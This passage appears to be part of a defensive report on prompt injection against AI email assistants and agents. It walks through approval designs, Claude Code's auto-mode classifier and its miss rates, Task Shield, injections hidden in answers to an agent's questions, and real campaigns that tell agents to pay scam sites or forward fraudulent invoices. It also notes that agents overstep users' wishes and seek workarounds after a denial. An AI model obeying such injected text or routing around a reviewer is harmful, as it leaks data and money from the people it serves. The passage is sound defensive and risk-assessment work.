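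No single row is enough. Combining a list of approved contacts with stored web pages stops leaks through both messages to strangers and web requests, and neither control requires a new architecture. The employee can still forward her flight number if her partner is on the list.

A fixed plan with a recipient policy would suit her better if she often writes to new people. When she types a new client's address in her request, the address is trusted for that message only. The stranger's request for the figures fails earlier, because the plan made from her request for a flight number never opens them.

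The hardest task to preserve under these limits is one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' own examples, a reply that gives the sender the information he asks for. The sender is an outsider who legitimately chooses what the assistant looks up and receives the result. A fixed plan can ensure that the reply goes only to him, but he may ask for more than the employee intended. Permitted-reader labels would block the excess, but they would also block any harmless private detail that he wasn't already entitled to read. Someone still has to decide what the sender may receive, because the employee's request doesn't specify it.

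False content needs its own rules. If the assistant also had a payment tool, that tool's policy should accept a supplier's account number only from the supplier's record, even if the latest email from the supplier's address gives a different one.

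## Approval of actions by people and by automated reviewers

Fixed rules leave some decisions open, such as how much to tell a client who emails the employee with a question. When the assistant proposes a reply, the application can ask the employee to approve it, have another model judge it, or send it without review.

Asking a user to approve an action takes her time and protects her only if she reads the request. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is usually a language model itself, and attackers can search for its mistakes. Skipping review makes sense for an action that discloses nothing and is easy to undo, such as saving a draft, but many people skip it much more widely. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

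In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little insight or control.

### What an approval request must show

An approval prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" leaves the user "essentially guessing", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Showing the command may not help much, because a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them and automatic approval to 80.

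For the email assistant, an informative request needs to show three things:

- the real recipient, meaning the full address and whether the employee has written to it before;
- the data leaving, including what an attachment was built from;
- the origin of the request, meaning whether the recipient and the task came from the employee or from somebody else's text.

For the stranger's injection, the approval request might show her that the assistant is about to send the latest sales figures to an outside address she has never used, and that the address comes from an email she didn't mention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action can be undone.

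The application has to take the facts it shows for approval from its own records, because a misled model could describe a harmful message as a routine reply to a client. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes showing the labels from information-flow control, which an attacker cannot alter. Approval must apply only to the exact call shown, so the application should ask again if any input changes.

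Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into its report, and it then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

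| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

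Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The last version added only a statement of what the facts meant together, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. It made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with the log and with the last version.

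Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. An employee who sees one attack among thousands of harmless requests will probably do worse. The better versions also took about twice as long to judge as the short description, so an application can't use them often without tiring people.

### Approval fatigue and the study of 1,053 developers

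People pay less attention to approval requests as the requests repeat, an effect known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew which command was dangerous.

A coding study used 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused about 17% of the dangerous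 commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The two reviewers also made overlapping mistakes. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone, since a second reviewer adds little if the person approves nearly everything.

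The study leaves out several things that matter for prompt injection:

- The planted commands were not prompt injections. Nobody had misled the agent, and no attacker had shaped the command to look like part of the task or to get past the classifier.
- The commands were clearly dangerous. The result doesn't show how either reviewer would handle a payment with one wrong digit in the account number.
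- The testers were working in a test environment, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. They may have been less careful than they would be at work.
- Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran the comparison to support making auto mode the default. It did not report how often either reviewer stopped harmless commands in this experiment.

These limits cannot fully explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The gap is strong evidence against relying on frequent approval prompts, but weaker evidence that auto mode would stop 89% of real attacks. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

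Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People did much better in an independent study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though no attacker was involved. People who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of these, and automated review blocked about 54%, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish which was better. Eighteen prompts are far fewer than a developer may see in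 a session, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal.

A third group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. A rule to ask therefore offers little protection if the person usually agrees.

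People reviewing an agent's finished work may still miss attacks that they missed when approving its actions. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compromised agents and had 303 people work with them on tasks such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the task and take little effort to check.

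### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then approves most read-only actions and edits within the project folder. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, the classifier, which can block an action before it runs.

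Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Injected text in a web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a misled agent's explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast first stage only decides whether to flag a call, and is set to flag too many rather than too few. A slower stage then reasons about each flagged call and makes the final decision. A separate detector scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it suspects one.

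When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

With an earlier version of the classifier, Anthropic measured three error rates:

- The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls made for Anthropic's employees.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.
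- It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

With only 52 cases, the last rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting the shared history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on artificial attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

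Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it lacks information about the user's systems. The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as blocking attempts to publish the code after the user writes "don't push", but a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises adding a rule that forbids the action.

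Hiding tool results from the classifier also prevents it from checking where a value came from. For example, it can't tell whether the account number in a payment came from the supplier's record or from an attacker's email.

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. In August 2026, however, an independent researcher reported frequent success against auto mode.

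### Checking each call against the user's task

Auto mode checks for dangerous actions that the user has not authorised. Task Shield (Jia, Qin and colleagues, *The Task Shield*, 2024) instead checks whether an action helps with what the user requested. An instruction that looks harmless can fail this check. For example, if the user asks for a summary of an article, posting the summary on social media does not help with that request.

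Task Shield uses a language model to extract the user's goals from the user's messages. It then extracts every instruction from the agent's messages and the tool results, and scores how much each instruction contributes to each goal. If an instruction contributes to none of the goals, Task Shield sends the agent a warning and a reminder of the goals. It also blocks any tool call that fails the check.

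On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest of three attacks from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks during these attacks, 69.8% compared with 50.1% without Task Shield. But the attacks did not adapt to the defence, and the paper acknowledges that adaptive ones might succeed. Unlike auto mode's classifier, Task Shield reads the tool results, so an attacker can write text aimed at it as well as at the agent.

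The test is also lenient, since an instruction passes if it contributes even slightly to one goal. A payment to the wrong account still looks like a step towards paying an invoice. Open-ended requests pose a similar problem. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the list defines the tasks, and an attacker's extra item may look like one of them.

### When the agent asks a question

An agent that doesn't understand a request can ask the user what she meant, which should prevent mistakes. But the answer also enters the context window, and the agent expects it to contain instructions.

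*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested injections that arrive in the reply to an agent's question, using 728 scenarios based on AgentDojo. The researchers removed one necessary detail from each request, such as a recipient or a date, so that the agent had to ask for it. The reply supplied the detail but also contained an attacker's instruction. They compared this with the usual test, in which the request is complete and the injection arrives in a tool result.

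When the injection came in the reply, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% in the usual test to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed near zero in both tests. A filter for suspicious text reduced Gemini 3 Flash's rate only to 27.0%, and a limit on the available tools reduced it to 23.9%.

Most of this increase occurred only when an outsider's text arrived as the answer to the agent's question. When the agent had asked a question but the injection arrived in an ordinary tool result, success rates rose by only 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points for the Gemini models, hardly changed for some others, and fell for DeepSeek and Qwen models. The attack therefore requires an outsider who can write part of the answer. If the employee types the answer in the application, an outsider's text can get in only if she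 pastes it. If the assistant collects answers by email or through another agent, the application should treat them as untrusted content.

An approval request that accepts only "yes" or "no" avoids most of this problem because the answer can't contain an instruction. Avoiding questions altogether is also risky. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, but the classifier may let a risky action through when the user's intent is ambiguous.

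### Choosing a reviewer for each action

Automated review suits frequent actions whose danger can be judged from the tool call alone, as long as the employer can tolerate the reviewer occasionally missing a harmful one. For the email assistant, these include archiving and labelling messages, and opening web pages when the context contains no confidential data. A person asked to approve each of these actions would soon stop reading the requests.

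It is best to save the employee's attention for rare decisions that depend on something only she knows, such as what a client may receive or whether she intends to pay a new supplier. Designs that plan around data labels can reduce the number of approval requests. Hossain and colleagues also suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending a person only those where it lacks evidence. For one agent in their tests, software that blocked both violations and unclear cases cut malicious runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120. It also reduced completed harmless runs from 104 to 100. They have not yet tested sending the unclear cases to people.

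Some actions need a fixed limit because a single mistake would be unacceptable, or because neither a person nor an automated reviewer can see what makes the action wrong. If an automated reviewer missed 7% of attacks, ten independent attacks in separate sessions would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one past it. People who refuse only one dangerous request in seven would not catch enough of the attacks it missed. A refusal also stops only that one call, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternatives after a denial.

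The assistant should therefore have no way to send the sales figures outside the company, even with approval. Approval also shouldn't override a payment tool's limits on account numbers and total spending. If the employee occasionally has to send the figures to an outside auditor, she can use her own mail program.

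## How common attacks are outside the laboratory

A reviewer that misses 7% of attacks will let about seven through in a year if the email assistant receives 100, and probably none if it receives two. No reliable public figure exists for how many injections reach a typical mailbox. Two large scans give some idea of how common they are on web pages, and security companies have described several campaigns aimed at agents. An assessor should check what each of these reports counted before using it.

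### Planted, read, attempted and completed

An injection on a web page does no harm until an agent reads it and acts on it. Reports often mix four counts that each need different evidence, as the stages of a single attack do.

| Count | Evidence needed | What public reports offer |
|---|---|---|
| Injections planted | A scan of pages or messages | 12,075 in a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses |
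| Injections that an agent read | Logs of what applications sent to their models | Very little |
| Harmful actions attempted | Logs of tool calls | Mostly results from test agents |
| Harmful actions completed | Changed systems, or missing money or data | A handful of victims |

The last entry comes from Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), which in May put the number of documented victims at a handful. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no commercial reason to play the number down. The true number may still be higher, because a leak, unlike the Cline compromise, may leave no public trace.

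### One page in 124,000

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by grouping similar ones. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were instructions meant for an AI system. These appeared on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000 of those searched, at 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website).

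Suppose an agent opens 200 pages every working day, or about 50,000 a year. If it chose pages at random, it would open a page containing an injection about once every two and a half years. A company with 1,000 such agents could expect about 400 such visits a year.

Real agents don't choose pages at random, and injections are concentrated in certain places. One wording pattern appeared on 1,463 pages at just two hosts. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, but rates were higher for job listings and shopping, even on some popular sites. A recruiter's agent would therefore probably encounter more injections than an agent that books flights.

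In this sample, site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that other organisations had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. Comments and similar posts by users accounted for only 1.8%, on 127 pages.

### What the instructions ask for

To study what injections were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 from targeted searches of two services that catalogue internet-connected servers, bringing the collection to 15,387. The additions don't measure prevalence. Some injections have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

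| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain private data | 13 | 10 |

The injections in the first row are less dangerous than they sound. Of these, 8,469 ask for useless output such as random numbers, which would mostly annoy a company that collects web pages. Another 157 contain commands, for example to delete files or database tables. Adding the 13 attempts to obtain data gives at most 170 injections, or about 1% of the collection, that try to run commands or steal data.

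Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning Common Crawl. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks or were meant to guide AI summaries, keep AI agents away, or get a business recommended in AI search results. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these seemed to be experiments or jokes. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

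Repeated scans showed a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. At that pace, the number would triple in a year, but three months are weak evidence of a trend. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and attackers can automate more of their work.

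Google counted planted text in its scan and reported no hijacked agents, although AI News (2026) opened its report on the scan by saying that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes injections on real websites, but Khodayari and colleagues note that it does not estimate how common they are.

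### How long injections last and how often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection. The share was 77% at six months and 66% at a year. Many of these injections are old, but the figures don't measure how long a new one will last, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had already removed theirs. In January 2026, the researchers revisited the injections placed in ordinary page elements and found that about 34% had disappeared, some because a job advertisement had expired.

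They then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the page containing each injection, which was supplied in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the model received only the page's plain text, 1.1% when it received the page's code or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% when it received the server's full response. Small models had the highest rate, at 8% on plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed 0.6% of injections across all formats.

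The lowest rates are partly due to errors. About a quarter of the trials with the full response and a fifth of those with the page's code failed because the page was too long for some models. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still followed its instructions.

Planted text also doesn't always reach the model. About half of the injections in the collection were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends before the page. A tool that passes on only a page's text drops them. The 3.9% rate may therefore understate how often models follow the injections that reach them.

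These trials measured summaries, so they don't show how often an agent would call a tool. The results also reflect the attackers' methods more than the models' limits. 54 patterns of wording account for 95% of the injections, and 99% of the injections directly order the model to abandon its task. Developers train models against this kind of attack. Adaptive attacks on similar models succeed far more often.

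### Pages that ask agents to pay

Some campaigns are more purposeful. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a site disguised as documentation for a Python package. Its operator filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly, and hid text instructing agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. Human visitors saw the same payment options. Zscaler, which sells protection against such pages, linked the operator to ten code repositories that pointed to similar sites.

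To test the site, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, set no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models without real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models classified it as genuine in some conditions, but none did when they were also shown the real site.

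The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier scams. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the scammer may have chosen the low price to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, a cap on each payment would not have helped, but a list of approved payees would have.

Zscaler had found planted text and had made test agents pay, but it called the test results "measurable real-world impact". An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses (*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, 2026). Zscaler's report does not show such losses.

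### Invoice fraud with a second reader

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, detected invoice fraud that used hidden text to target AI assistants. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target companies. They wrote mostly to financial controllers and attached invoices for about $88,000. The hidden text contained instructions for an assistant to forward the email and its attachment to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address.

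This request would get past a rule that lets the employee's assistant write only to colleagues. The invoice would then reach the payments team from a colleague's account, which would make it more convincing. A policy that also checks where an address came from would block the message, because the stranger's email supplied the address.

Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any assistant forwarding an invoice or say how many emails Sublime saw, so the case is evidence only that attackers planted the text.

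*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar find by Barracuda, which also sells email security. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an AI assistant's summary describe the message as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Most hidden text in email seems to be aimed at AI security tools. Scholten and Filar (2026), writing for Sublime in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, say that attempts to fool these tools account for almost all the injections the company sees. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told the scanner to classify it as harmless.

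Sublime Security's count includes messages that other researchers would leave out. In May 2026, two of its researchers, Bertiger and Wescott, gave examples of scam emails with hidden text taken from an Adidas newsletter and a romance novel. The text was meant to make the scams look like ordinary mail and contained no instructions, so most definitions of prompt injection would exclude them. Sublime also uses the term "direct" differently. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack "direct" if it tries to make an assistant act, even when it arrives in a stranger's email. Bertiger and Wescott considered attacks on assistants that manage mailboxes mostly proofs of concept as of May 2026.

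Counting hiding techniques can also overstate how common prompt injection is, because attackers use the same techniques for other purposes. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters of a kind known from prompt injection research. The sender used them to split words such as "funding" so that email filters would miss those words. The characters did not hide instructions for a model.

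### What web scans miss

Common Crawl collects public pages, so it doesn't contain anyone's inbox or shared drive, and it skips most social media and other sites that require a login. The email assistant gets most of its text from places that neither scan could cover.

Microsoft (2026) described an invoice fraud campaign in which the sender posed as chief executives in more than a million emails and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. This was ordinary fraud against people, but if a campaign of that size included an injection, the number of emails carrying it would be about 100 times the number of affected pages in Khodayari and colleagues' sample.

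The scans also miss some injections on public pages. A site can show an injection only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to all other visitors, including Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases in text, so they could miss injections in images, other languages or unfamiliar wording. They therefore call their count a lower bound. The 2025 email about a company restructuring, which read like routine office correspondence, might well have escaped a search for known phrases.

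An assessor can get a more relevant figure from the company's own records. If a search of 100,000 incoming emails for hidden text and instructions to AI systems finds nothing, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three injections per 100,000 emails. This bound assumes that the emails are independent, and it covers only injections that the search would recognise. Logs of the text that reached the model are even better, because they supply the second of the four counts.

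### Why an average says little about a chosen target

The rate of attacks per page or per email describes attackers who don't care whom they reach. An attacker who wants one company's sales figures decides how many messages to send it, regardless of the average across all companies.

Suppose attackers choose ten companies out of 10,000 and send each 300 injections. If the attempts are independent and succeed at the 0.21% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra, each chosen company has about a 47% chance of at least one successful attack. Averaged over all 10,000 companies, the chance is about 0.05%. An assessor at one of the ten who relied on the average would underestimate the company's risk by a factor of 1,000.

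A company rarely knows in advance whether it is one of the ten, and a year without incidents is weak evidence that it isn't. It can judge its risk better by considering what an outsider could gain from an attack and what fraud it already receives. In the October campaign, the sender appears to have researched the target companies and used a variation of the financial controller's username in the forwarding address. A finance department that already gets invoice fraud written specifically for it should expect some of those emails to carry injections too, since adding hidden text takes almost no extra effort.

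## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some harmful actions usually remain possible after a developer has tested the email assistant and limited its tools. Someone at the employer then has to decide whether the assistant is worth this remaining risk, called the residual risk.

### The choices and who makes them

The employer has four choices. It can accept the risk and use the assistant as it is. It can reduce the risk further by adding a control or removing a tool. It can transfer part of the risk through insurance or a contract that makes the supplier pay for some losses. Or it can avoid the risk by dropping a function or the whole assistant.

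Transferring a risk to an insurer can cover the cost of a client's claim, but whoever received the sales figures still has them. Refusing a risk can mean giving up only one tool. For example, the employer could refuse the tool that sends messages to any address and keep the assistant for searching and summarising mail.

David C's test is whether a system can tolerate the remaining risk. If it can't, it may be a poor use of a language model. The test depends on the consequences of a successful attack, so a supplier can't show that a system passes by describing how good its defences are. David C also wants the people who own the risk to understand that no product removes it, and to be wary of any supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

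If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task can sometimes be done without the assistant. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. If the employee mainly wants her partner to have her flight details, a mail rule can forward every confirmation from the airline without a language model.

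The decision belongs to a risk owner, someone who answers for the harm and has the authority to switch the assistant off. The assessor supplies evidence but shouldn't accept the risk on the employer's behalf. Large organisations often record such decisions in a risk register. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how these registers can bring the risks of individual systems to senior leaders' attention. A sales manager could reasonably accept the risk of some misfiled mail, but someone more senior should decide whether to accept the risk of a leak that might lose the company its largest client.

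### Binding duties

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but many of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, such as the CV scorer in David C's example. An assistant that handles ordinary office mail would normally not be high-risk. The Act has no separate category for agents, so classification depends mainly on what a system is for.

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks and judge the remaining ones acceptable. The provider must also make the system resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use or output. That description fits prompt injection well, although the Act doesn't name it. The system must keep logs automatically, and a person must be able to stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep the logs for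 at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

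Data protection law is more likely to affect the email assistant. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer must protect personal data in proportion to the risk, and must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. These rules cover a leak of clients' details whether or not the assistant is high-risk under the AI Act.

### Standards and official advice

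ETSI, a European standards organisation, published the technical specification TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, a European standard based on that specification, and named indirect prompt injection among the risks. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. David C's advice on awareness, design and monitoring follows the structure of the 2025 specification.

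NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence". In *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's AI centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

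The centre began work on standards for agents in February 2026, covering security, identity and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury thinks this work could influence purchasing requirements and what regulators expect of the companies they supervise, even though the guidance is voluntary. In November, NIST also published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which defines terms for attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft focuses on agents, according to NIST's bulletin.

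A company that borrows definitions from official guidance should check whether those definitions cover prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as significant action by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. In a prompt injection, an attacker does instruct the agent, so an employer that copied this definition into its own procedures could leave out the attack on the email assistant. NIST's general definition of a cybersecurity incident would include the attack, because it covers anything that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority.

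OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications, but its list is advisory. Neither the AI Act nor NIST's existing framework sets an attack success rate below which an agent is acceptable, so the employer has to set its own limit and be able to defend it.

### How responsibility is divided

The Frontier Model Forum says that developers, deployers, tool providers, outside services and users share responsibility for agent security. As an industry body, it has an interest in spreading responsibility beyond model developers, but the division is sensible as long as each party is responsible for what it can change.

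| Party | What it controls | What it should give the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model follows injected instructions | Attack success rates, with the number of attempts and the safeguards used; notice of model changes |
| Application builder | Tools, credentials, fixed limits and logs | A map of trust boundaries, test results and known gaps |
| Tool provider | What the tool does and returns | Notice before its behaviour or description changes |
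| Deploying organisation | Which staff, data and permissions the assistant has, and whether to use it at all | A written decision and clear instructions to staff |
| User | What she connects, pastes in and approves | Prompt reports of anything unexpected |

An employer that builds its own assistant on a developer's API is both builder and deployer, so it can't expect an outside supplier to have tested the complete application. If it buys a finished product instead, the contract should specify who reports flaws and how quickly, and who can switch the product off.

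The user has the weakest position of anyone in the table. The Forum notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, but the user may have no way to tell what an outsider could do with those permissions. Since people approve most of the dangerous requests they see, an employer shouldn't count on an employee's approval as the last protection against a severe loss.

### The email assistant in numbers

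Suppose the employer gives the assistant to 200 employees, who together receive 200,000 messages a month from outside. One message in 20,000 is hostile, 1% of hostile messages lead to a harmful tool call, and the controls miss 11% of those calls. These figures are invented, though 11% is also the share of planted commands that auto mode missed in Anthropic's study.

200,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10 hostile messages a month, or 120 a year

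120 × 1% = 1.2 harmful calls a year

1.2 × 11% = 0.132 completed actions a year

This works out to about one completed action every seven and a half years. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 12%.

The result looks more precise than it is. If each of the three rates were three times as high, the assistant would complete 3.6 harmful actions a year. If each were a third as high, it would complete about one every 200 years. The share of hostile messages is the hardest rate to estimate.

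The average also leaves out an attacker who targets this company. Each hostile message has a 0.11% chance of success (1% × 11%). An attacker who sends two messages every working day for a year makes about 500 attempts and, if the attempts are independent, has about a 42% chance of succeeding at least once.

The average also gives every completed action the same weight. The next table shows what 0.132 actions a year would cost if they were all of one kind.

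| Completed action | Can the employer undo it? | Loss each time | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a client's message in the wrong folder | Yes, if someone notices | $100 | $13 |
| Sends a colleague a false instruction | Partly, if the colleague hasn't acted on it | $5,000 | $660 |
| Sends the sales figures to a stranger | No | $2 million | $264,000 |

Suppose the assistant saves each employee an hour a week, worth $50, for 46 weeks a year. The total saving is $460,000, so on average the assistant pays for itself even in the last row. This average is a poor reason to accept the leak, because a company that would go bankrupt after losing $2 million can't spread the loss over several years. The average loss could also be higher. If the persistent attacker is after the sales figures, a 42% chance of losing $2 million averages $840,000, far more than the assistant saves.

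The employer should compare the assistant with a safer version of it, as well as with having no assistant. A list of approved recipients would prevent the assistant from emailing the figures to a stranger, which costs an average of $264,000 a year even without a persistent attacker. If the list made the assistant 10% less useful, it would cost the employer $46,000 a year.

### Measured rates or fixed limits

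Some employers may want to deploy an assistant once tests show a low enough attack success rate. Others may insist on a fixed limit wherever the harm would be irreversible.

Employers already accept that staff sometimes send mail to the wrong person or fall for fraud. Requiring perfect security from an assistant could mean rejecting one that makes fewer such mistakes than the people using it. Fixed limits can also make an assistant less useful. CaMeL, for instance, more than halved the number of harmless tasks completed in one test. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deterministic controls may not balance security and usefulness well on their own, and suggests combining them with classifiers. Staff who find the approved assistant useless may also turn to one that the company hasn't checked.

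However, attackers look for attacks that the tests left out. A message that fools one copy of the assistant may also fool many others, which is less likely among 200 employees. If the first successful attack does irreversible harm, the employer learns only after the loss that its estimate was wrong.

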